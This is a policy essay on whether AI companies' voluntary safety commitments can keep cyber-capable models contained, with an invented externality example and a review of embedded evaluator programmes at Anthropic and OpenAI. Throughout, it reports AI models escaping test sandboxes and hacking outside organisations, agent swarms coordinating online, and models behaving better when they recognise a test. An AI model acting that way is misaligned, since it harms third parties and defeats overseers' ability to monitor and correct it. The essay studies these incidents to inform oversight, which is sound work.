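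Some promises failed for lack of money and computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then the team's two leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it, saying it was integrating the work into its wider research. OpenAI had given itself four years to use the computing power, so the deadline had not passed when it dissolved the team.

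Other companies released models before publishing safety reports on them, or without publishing one at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was keeping them. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its own safety report, saying none was needed because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety document in August.

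Google and OpenAI could defend themselves because the 2023 promise covered only "significant" releases, and the companies decided which releases those were. OpenAI had the better case because GPT-4.1 was less capable than other models the company already offered, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's best model at the time and anyone could use it. A three-week delay matters because a safety report is meant to let people judge a model before they depend on it.

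Companies have also reported smaller lapses themselves. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, which nobody outside the company would otherwise have known. The lapse probably did no harm, and disclosing it is what one would hope for from a company that takes its own rules seriously.

### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have also kept promises when doing so had drawbacks for them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It had not established that the model needed the safeguards, but its framework called for erring on the side of caution. The safeguards required extra computing and blocked some harmless scientific questions. A few days earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed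 the security requirement that came with them, so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against the most sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic faced much harsher consequences in February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause. The US Defense Department demanded that it lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The limits concerned what customers may do, so the episode is little direct evidence about containment, but it does show that a company can keep to a position when a very powerful customer objects. Anthropic had also written the limits into its contract, which put it in a stronger position than a public declaration would have.

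OpenAI's conduct this year is the case closest to the scientists' concerns. It suspended some Astra development, consistent with the halt its framework required at the Critical level, and in September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. By then, the Hugging Face break-in had brought lawsuits and questions from Congress, so it is hard to know how much of this caution came from the framework and how much from that pressure. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was rated Critical for cybersecurity.

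Companies also made some costly decisions that they had not promised to make. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems first. The company said that its framework had not required this. It gave up revenue because its leaders judged that a wider release would be dangerous, but they could have sold the model to everyone without breaking any promise.

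## Why might voluntary commitments fail to secure containment, and what is the reply?

Companies have kept some costly safety promises and loosened others. The case against relying on such promises does not assume dishonesty, because a company that makes them sincerely can still have good business reasons to spend too little on containment. The scientists did not set out this argument in their letter, so this reconstruction also draws on what signatories, mainly Yoshua Bengio, have said elsewhere, and on textbook economics.

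### The argument in five premises

1. When containment fails, outsiders bear much of the harm.
2. A company that slows down to contain its models loses ground to rivals that do not.
3. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping its promise.
4. The company that made a promise can rewrite it.
5. A promise does not bind companies that never made it.

The conclusion is that voluntary commitments alone will not reliably keep cyber-capable models contained. Each premise is a separate reason to doubt that they will, so refuting one weakens the case but does not defeat it.

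The letter contains the premise about harm to outsiders and implies the premise about what outsiders can see. In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, the scientists write that models compromised "the systems of external organizations". They also ask for "greater sharing of information and transparency about containment failures", which makes sense only if outsiders now see too little. They do not mention competition or revised promises. Their proposal for an international body suggests that they had in mind companies beyond any one country's reach, but they don't say so.

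The premise about rivals comes mostly from Bengio. In support of a California AI safety bill, Bengio (2024) argued that nobody could expect companies to put safety first when the incentives to put profit first were "so immense". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, he rejected the companies' claim that a race traps them, saying that they could slow down but that "we shouldn't count on it."

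On Bengio's view, a company might well keep a promise to slow down, but it would be a mistake to plan on it. This is more careful than the claim that competition leaves companies no choice, which would imply that such a promise is worthless.

Two weeks later, Bengio (2026) told AI researchers in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* that safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The New York Times report on OpenAI's ignored warnings looks like an example. According to the summary reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, executives told the employees that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

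Bengio has also addressed the other premises. In April, Anthropic alone had chosen which companies would get early access to its Mythos model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reported that Bengio objected to "private individuals" deciding the fate of everyone else's infrastructure. In the same interview, he put Chinese developers about six months behind American ones and warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from an openly released model. A promise made in Washington doesn't constrain Chinese developers or prevent people from removing those safeguards. On visibility, Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, called companies' internal and often private development of AI a threat to society.

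In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an essay for TIME, Bengio (2026) described the summer's incidents as "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". That makes containment more important, but it is not a reason to distrust voluntary commitments, because someone could share his fear and still think the companies are best placed to deal with the risk.

The premise about rewriting comes from economics, where it is called the commitment problem. A promise can be sensible to make, but whoever made it will want to change the terms when keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revisions of their safety frameworks fit this pattern.

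Bengio is one of 420 signatories. At the UN he asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance and proof of safety to independent experts, and the letter contains none of these. His speeches help explain why someone might distrust voluntary commitments, but they are poor evidence of what the other signatories think.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The figures in this example are invented to show how one works.

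Suppose proper containment for a round of tests costs a company $10m and eliminates a 5% chance of an incident. The incident would cost the company $50m and everyone else $500m.

The company expects containment to save it 5% of $50m, or $2.5m. Containment would cost it $10m, so it declines. Its sums are correct, but they leave out other people's losses. With those included, containment saves 5% of $550m, or $27.5m, which is well worth $10m.

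A penalty can change the result. The company will spend $10m to avoid a 5% risk only if it stands to lose at least $200m. It already stands to lose $50m, so a $150m penalty makes up the difference if it is sure to be imposed. If only half of incidents come to light, the penalty has to be $300m. The economist Gary Becker made the same point about crime in 1968, arguing that deterrence depends on both the size of the punishment and the chance of getting caught.

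If containment costs C, the chance of an incident is p, the company's own loss from an incident is L, and the share of incidents detected is d, the break-even penalty is (C/p − L)/d.

| Share of incidents detected | Break-even penalty per detected incident |
|---|---|
| All | $150m |
| Half | $300m |
| One in ten | $1.5bn |

These figures hold only if the company loses its own $50m whether or not anyone finds out. If that loss came entirely from bad publicity, a secret incident would cost the company nothing, and the penalty at a detection rate of one half would be $350m. California's maximum penalty of $1m per violation would add at most $50,000 to the company's expected loss, assuming one violation per incident.

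The penalty could also come from lawsuits. If victims recovered 30% of their $500m in losses, the company would face the same $150m. Bengio's proposal for compulsory liability insurance would work similarly, because an insurer that expects to pay for incidents has a reason to charge careless companies more.

The example also shows when a promise would be enough. If the company thought the chance of an incident was above 20%, it would pay for containment out of self-interest, because 20% of $50m is $10m. Society would want it to pay if the chance was above about 1.8%. Self-interest is not enough between those two figures. OpenAI and Anthropic may have tightened their tests so quickly after July partly because they had just learned that the risk was higher than they had thought. A few years without incidents could lower their estimates again.

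Competition widens the range of incident probabilities at which a company would not contain its models voluntarily. Suppose containment also delays the company's next model and shifts $40m of its profits to a rival. Containment now costs the company $50m, so it would pay voluntarily only if an incident were certain, and the break-even penalty rises from $150m to $950m. Society loses little from the delay, because the rival gains roughly what the company loses. If every company had to contain its models, the company would keep most of that $40m.

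A company can therefore sincerely want a rule for everybody and still not adopt it alone. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both asked the UN Security Council for controls on their own technology (Borenstein, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The example would lead us to expect such requests, and they need not be hypocritical. Bengio described the same logic between countries in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026): "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa, right?"

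### What the example leaves out

Real companies don't know the chance of an incident. A developer that trusts its own sandbox will underestimate it, as OpenAI presumably did before July, and a penalty based on the true risk will then be too small to change the developer's behavior. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If a model shut down a region's hospitals, the harm could exceed anything a court could collect, and much of it would not be financial. The threat of having to pay afterwards is a weak deterrent against harm of that size, which is an argument for rules that apply beforehand.

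The argument also omits points in the companies' favour. Many people who run them care about more than money, and Anthropic gave up revenue when it kept Mythos from general release. Potential victims can also protect themselves, as Hugging Face did when it caught the intruders. And containment can be partial, so a company that declines to spend $10m on it might still get most of the protection for $1m.

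The most important assumption is that outsiders lose ten times as much as the company. That may not have been true of the summer's incidents. The known damage to victims was fairly limited, while OpenAI paused some of its training and faced lawsuits and questions from Congress, so it probably lost more than Hugging Face did. It is more plausible that outsiders would bear much of the harm from an attack on critical infrastructure, which the scientists fear but which has not happened.

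### LeCun's diagnosis

Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who did not sign the letter, says he has "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

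LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a new company, AMI Labs, that is developing world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He therefore has a commercial interest in how people see the leading developers, but people without that interest have reached a similar view. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who says that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents" and that better security practices may be the more attainable place to start. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026), objected to a popular retelling that used the phrase "AI civilizations", but agreed that OpenAI's incident showed a need for much better testing and sandboxing.

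LeCun's view is very close to one of the two readings in the scientists' letter. The scientists write that people can see the incidents as a lapse in standard practice, "preventable with stronger sandboxes and procedures". LeCun would only change "preventable" to "totally preventable". There is hardly any dispute about what went wrong with the sandboxes.

The dispute is over the remedy, and blaming bad engineering doesn't settle it, because bad engineering is one of the most common reasons for compulsory rules. Cities inspect lifts and electrical wiring, even though these have no goals of their own. If LeCun is right that many developers do not understand cybersecurity, their assurances about their own sandboxes are less credible. The security experts in Hall's article attribute the problem to engineering and also call for tighter oversight.

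But his diagnosis does support a good argument for voluntary action. Many engineering faults are cheap to fix. If containment in the invented example cost $1m instead of $10m, the company would buy it even with no penalty for going without it, because it expects to save $2.5m. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is surely one of the cheaper measures. On this view, the companies made embarrassing mistakes, have learned from them, and will spend the small sums needed out of self-interest, without a new institution to make them.

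But the check was just as easy to do before the summer. Anthropic's tests ran with an open connection for months, and the same firm's tests also let out several other developers' models. Either the companies had not noticed that the precaution was worth taking, or it would have caused delays that they did not want. If they had not noticed, they will probably do better now, but if they were avoiding delays, they are still under the same pressure to skip the check.

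LeCun goes further than the letter's security reading when he says that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". This is only partly true, because the testers asked the models to break into something but not to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI itself called its models' actions misaligned. Like LeCun, Anthropic at first blamed its operations more than its models, but it later withdrew that judgement.

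Bengio replies that the engineering diagnosis will not stay true for long. At a UN event in September, he said that serious risk requires a system with a misaligned goal, enough ability to pursue it, and surroundings that let it act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). A sandbox removes only the last. He considers it "almost certain" that, without progress on alignment, some future AI will be smart enough to get past the defences. It might not need a technical flaw, because it could persuade a person to let it out.

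Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne makes the related point in Hall's article that defenders developed their practices against human attackers, who have to sleep, unlike 10,000 coordinated agents. The AI Security Institute's result on its Zero Energy network also suggests that specialists' defences are less durable than they were a year ago. But this disagreement is about how long good sandboxes will be enough, so LeCun and Bengio could both want every cyber-capable model in a better sandbox now.

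### Would reputation do the work of a penalty?

A company that lets its model hack strangers may lose customers, staff and the trust of governments. In the example, $150m of such losses would have the same effect as a $150m fine. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, about a hundredth of one percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September. If investors cut the company's valuation by even that much after each incident, no regulator would be needed in the example.

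There is some sign of this pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding off on selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety efforts. But reputational pressure works best when the people harmed are the customers. In the same article, Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the news agency AP that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. One likely reason is that a crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas a business that uses a model to write software loses nothing when the model breaks into someone else's company. The business may even take the break-in as evidence that the model is good.

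Companies also lose reputation only for failures that people hear about. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had missed and got weeks of bad press for it. Google kept quiet about similar incidents for seven weeks after learning of them. If customers punish disclosed failures severely, the next company has a reason to keep quiet. A fine for the incident itself gives it the same reason. This is a good argument for making the penalty for hiding a failure much larger than the penalty for having one.

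Some industries have set up organisations that use companies' concern for their reputations to improve safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect each member's plants and shows chief executives how their plants compare. The companies feared that one more bad accident, at anyone's plant, would put them all out of business. Frontier developers may now be in a similar position, since OpenAI's incident brought scrutiny to its rivals within days.

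The nuclear companies also had a federal regulator that could shut a plant down. The American chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began with neither outside inspections nor real sanctions. In 2000, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members and found no evidence that joining made a company clean up faster. Self-policing seems to work better when someone inspects the members and a government can step in, but then it is not entirely voluntary.

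### Speed, and rules that go out of date

Companies can act faster than governments. Within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched its own records, published what it found and changed how it runs tests. A legislature might not have held its first hearing in that time. Companies have also been quick to commit to outside checks. ABC News reported that Amodei committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to giving independent evaluators continuing access, and that Altman promised OpenAI would follow. Altman said his company did not need to wait for legislation.

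This is the best evidence for voluntary action, because the promises led to changes that no law required. It would be foolish to replace a repair that takes a week with one that takes two years. But containment is mainly about prevention, and the companies acted quickly only after the break-ins. OpenAI had weeks of warnings beforehand and restarted its tests anyway.

Compulsory reporting need not slow fixes down either, because a company can fix its sandbox first and file a report afterward. The objection is stronger against a rule that requires a regulator to approve each change, since a company might then leave a known flaw unfixed while it waited for permission.

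Another reply is that fixed rules go out of date. In April, the best model only sometimes finished the AI Security Institute's easier test network. On 1 December, the institute reported that two newer models had broken into its hardest network on every attempt they completed. A law that defined "cyber-capable" by April's results would already need rewriting, while a company can revise its own policy quickly.

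How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it covers. A rule that a test machine must have no route to outside systems would have made sense ten years ago and will probably still make sense in ten years. The same is true of a duty to report break-ins. Rules about which internet connections are safe for which models will become outdated much faster, and the scientists would leave those to an expert body that can update its standards.

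Voluntary commitments also go out of date. The companies' 2025 frameworks, for example, barely covered where to run a hacking test. Transformer reported early in 2026 that companies had expanded their safety commitments over the previous year, but Bengio told it that models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. The freedom to update a promise helps only if the company does so in time, and the company can also use that freedom to weaken the promise.

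### Promises that turn into law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can also argue that these commitments help lawmakers write later laws, because companies try a practice and find out what works before lawmakers make it compulsory. This has happened with safety frameworks, which companies first wrote voluntarily and California now requires. Lawmakers would have found requiring frameworks harder if no company had written one. The signatories of the Accord accept that its measures may also become law.

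This is a good reason to welcome promises, but it partly weakens the case for relying on them, since a promise that needs to become law was not enough by itself. It is also uncertain when the law will arrive. Congress has still not passed the regulation that companies expected to replace their 2023 commitments. The promises may have reduced the pressure to legislate, though nobody can know what Congress would have done without them.

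Advocates of binding rules have the same problem. Bengio calls for institutions and treaties with guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Yet he writes that he does not expect enough government regulation in time. In his essay for researchers, he recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, and that rivalry killed the plan within a year. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968. If a treaty on AI takes half as long, containment will depend mostly on voluntary commitments for the next decade.

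### Insufficient is not the same as useless

The five premises support the claim that voluntary commitments are insufficient, meaning that some companies will still run dangerous tests without proper containment if only promises restrain them. They give little support to the claim that commitments are useless, meaning that companies would behave the same without them. Employees can quote a promise when an executive wants to skip a check, and journalists and regulators can judge the company by it. The scientists evidently don't think voluntary action is useless, since their most urgent request is that organisations adopt airgapping by choice.

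The argument also doesn't show that laws would do better, because several of its premises apply to law too. A regulator that detects one incident in ten needs enormous fines, just as the table suggests. Legislators can rewrite a statute under pressure from industry, and an American law does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Voluntary commitments can sometimes include companies that a national law doesn't reach. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 alongside its American competitors. So the premise about companies outside the pledge supports an international agreement, binding or not.

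The main advantages of law are that it can give inspectors a right of entry, penalize companies for withholding information, and apply to every competitor in a country at once. How much these advantages matter is a factual question, and further evidence could change the answer.

| Premise | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders bear much of the harm | Full accounts of past incidents showing that developers paid most of the cost through damages, pauses and lost business |
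| Rivals gain if one company slows down | Companies that paused tests or delayed models keeping their customers, or rivals regularly pausing too |
| Outsiders cannot see whether a company keeps its promise | Inspectors with full access repeatedly finding no serious incidents beyond those the companies had disclosed |
| The company can rewrite its promise | Companies keeping containment promises unchanged through a period when doing so cost them a major release |
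| Companies outside the pledge are untouched | Non-signatories adopting the same containment practices, or customers refusing to buy from those that do not |

Some of this evidence may already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work this summer, and their sales figures for the following months would show whether rivals gained from the pauses. The number of undisclosed incidents is much harder to find out, because nobody outside the companies can count them unless they have access to company records or the companies have a duty to report.

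## How did Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers respond?

None of the frontier developers appears to have replied publicly to the scientists' letter. Reuters, The Canadian Press and BetaKit covered it the day it came out, but none quoted a company. It was easy for developers to stay silent because the scientists named none of them, which left no company with an accusation to answer, and set no deadline for action.

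Developers took many steps in the weeks around the letter, but mostly for reasons that predate it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a 23 October post about offline environments for training and testing its models, comes closest to what the scientists requested. But OpenAI had been moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes since the summer, and the post came ten days after the letter, which is hardly enough time for a company to rebuild its research systems.

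### How the coverage treated each developer

OpenAI got the most attention. BetaKit discussed no other developer by name and presented OpenAI's disclosure as the first of a growing number of similar ones. Landymore called the Hugging Face break-in the "most infamous example" and described a swarm of 1,000 agents that took over online message boards to talk to each other.

News reports mostly gave the other companies a sentence each, and some of those sentences were misleading. The Canadian Press wrote that Meta's model "accessed the internet on its own", which sounds like an escape, but Meta says a testing firm's configuration error gave the model access. The agency also wrote that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, while Anthropic now counts four incidents, and that Gemini hacked three companies "as part of a test", as if Google had intended it. Reuters mentioned xAI and Nvidia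 only as signatories of the Accord, since neither has disclosed a comparable incident. Landymore wrote that Sam Altman signed the Accord for OpenAI, but Greg Brockman signed it.

None of these reports compared how the companies behaved afterwards, so readers could not have distinguished Anthropic's unprompted disclosure from Google's seven weeks of silence.

### The employees' letter of July

The developers' staff had written their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. SiliconANGLE (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, all employees of companies building frontier models. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and the start-up Thinking Machines. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the count at 1,224 a day later and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz,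 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The employees were worried about automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to work with other countries to help create the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) linked the call for international cooperation to a long-held belief that an American pause would give China an advantage, and noted that some experts favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each side can check on the other.

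The request is good evidence for the premise that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, although it concerns the pace of development and doesn't directly address whether a test machine should have an internet connection. More than a thousand people inside the companies, including one chief executive, signed on to the idea that slowing down takes coordination. They would have had less need to ask a government if they thought their employers could safely slow down alone.

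They may also have had a commercial reason to want clear written rules, because unwritten ones had just cost them weeks of sales. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials had also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

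### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. On 12 September, Altman promised the same for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field.

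Within a week, outside experts had asked for this to become general practice. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) described a public letter organised by the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems for safety. More than 100 people signed it, including Hinton. They want evaluators inside every frontier developer to cover training, deployment, safeguards and any incident of real-world harm. Reuters used the phrase "independent oversight" for the October letter, but it describes this one much better.

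One signatory, David Duvenaud, used to lead an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic and now teaches at the University of Toronto. He told Vennavally-Rao that companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks. He believes evaluators need deep access, protection from retaliation, and freedom from political capture. He also said that OpenAI had not disclosed all of its incidents, though he thought the absolute risk was low for now.

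Critics quoted by the Associated Press saw the companies' September statements as an attempt to set the terms of their own regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that chooses the first evaluators and writes their contracts gives legislators a template, as the companies' safety frameworks did in California, and can leave out of it whatever the company finds inconvenient.

The case for the companies is that they acted before anyone required them to and that their leaders have publicly asked for controls. Duvenaud, who has no obvious reason to favor them, thinks the companies "really are scared" of losing control of their models and would prefer standard oversight of the whole industry.

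These two views are compatible, because an executive can sincerely want regulation and also want it to suit the company. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI later offered are better evidence than guesses about motives.

### Why an evaluator would want a desk inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model just before release. They had a short time to examine the final checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at the end of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on the day of the Accord, argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

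Apollo, a research group that began as a nonprofit and studies whether models deceive their developers, gives several reasons. A model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

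The point about procedures applies directly to containment. Testing the finished model would not have revealed that OpenAI's on-call staff had advised against stopping a suspicious run on 27 June. To learn that, somebody had to read the alert and the response to it, or talk to the people on call.

Apollo has an interest in the answer because it hopes to do this work itself, but its argument fits the events of the summer well.

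### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

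Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their access but overstates their power. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank cannot remove the examiner, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI's programme followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo is examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and METR is looking at misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models as they compute.

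| Assessor | Access | What it can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Its own reports, with no veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved employees | Two reports, including what it could not assess | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
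| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Its own findings | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work goes on | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

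Transluce has published many of the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will be able to read models' raw written reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to outsiders. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends. OpenAI covers the cost of computing but does not otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

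That last term, the public list of refusals, is useful because outsiders usually can't otherwise tell a clean inspection from one in which the company kept the inspector away from something important. The list won't reveal what the inspector missed, but it will show that the company refused access.

The restriction on internal-only models is a serious gap, because one such model caused most of the trouble in July. Under these terms, a Transluce assessor who found such a model misbehaving could not publish the result. The unredacted finding would go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority would hear of it, but the next company in Hugging Face's position would not be told.

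Apollo's agreement has a different weakness. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer had told Apollo that staff had let a suspicious run continue, Apollo would have to find the alert in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

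This is a fairly sensible way to keep gossip out of a safety report, but it works only if employees talk to the assessors. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. An engineer worried about management is unlikely to start that process.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research places great importance on its right to describe the terms it works under, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without that right, the terms would be secret and nobody outside OpenAI could make these criticisms.

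### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

It did not, at least so far. Altman promised "employee-like" access, and Transluce says plainly that its pilot is not comparable to that.

Sydney Von Arx, whose research group Nightingale helped uncover some of OpenAI's undisclosed incidents, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She compared their position to that of an employee who could discuss company business only with colleagues on an approved list. Access to Slack matters because staff at most technology companies argue in chat about whether to stop a test long before anyone writes a document about it.

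OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access "deep" and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

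Mowshowitz thought people should be glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and with credible partners, but should also say clearly that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, so a company can meet it with much less than employee-like access. If OpenAI now measures itself against the Accord, it has in effect dropped Altman's pledge without formally withdrawing it.

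Mowshowitz was more doubtful about Goodfire, whose work will mainly inform OpenAI's own researchers. He said it looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Helping a developer debug its training is useful, but it isn't oversight in any ordinary sense.

A dispute inside OpenAI made the pledge more sensitive. In October the company fired three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the rules then in force when dealing with outsiders. They feared that OpenAI would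 use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access, and they urged the company to keep Altman's promise.

The letter from Korbak and colleagues gives only their side of an employment dispute. Their worst fear about METR did not come true, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with it weeks later. The access was narrower than Altman had promised, but no public evidence links that to the firings. Their concern about their former colleagues is the more lasting problem. Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff no longer knew which conversations with outsiders could get them fired.

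### Nobody has the job of checking the sandbox

OpenAI's four assessments are mostly about alignment, which is understandable because the company thinks its models' behaviour was part of what went wrong in July. But the scientists' most urgent request was about containment, and none of the four groups' announced tasks includes trying the network connections on a test machine.

METR comes closest. Besides its review of the training run, it has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess the monitors that are supposed to catch a misbehaving model. OpenAI was not running those monitors on its July tests. METR can set its own priorities within the training run under review, so it could investigate an escape if it found one there, but it could not choose to examine a different run.

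The promise of embedded assessors therefore addresses the summer's incidents less fully than it seems to. A resident evaluator with general access, like METR's six at Anthropic, could at least ask whether anybody had checked the machines, but an evaluator with six weeks and a fixed subject probably won't ask.

There is less to compare for Google, Meta and xAI because the deadline for the Accord's signatories to hire an auditor has not yet passed.

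### METR's reports on Anthropic

METR's November reports on Anthropic are the best available test of what this kind of checking can do. They concern the speed of AI research, not containment, but in both cases only the company has the data, and it has reasons not to share it.

In September, before the letter, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, as Vennavally-Rao noted. The figure is hard to interpret because Claude could lead that much of the work without making the company's models improve any faster, for example if people spend the time they save on checking its work.

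METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, uses internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

In a separate review that month, METR, which had access to the records, concluded that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outside checks are most valuable when they let the public learn that an independent group disagrees with a company's assessment of its own risks. NPR reported that METR's findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for new regulation.

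However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up their own research. That reason is believable, because details of how a company doubled its pace of improvement would be valuable to every competitor, and spreading the acceleration would make things worse if it is dangerous. But readers can't repeat METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement. They also have to trust that Anthropic's redactions were as narrow as its terms require, which only METR and Anthropic can know.

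I'd expect redaction to matter less for containment.

The useful facts, such as the date someone last tried a connection or how long staff took to answer an alert, would not help a competitor build a better model. A company might reasonably hide the details of an unfixed flaw, but it could publish them after the fix.

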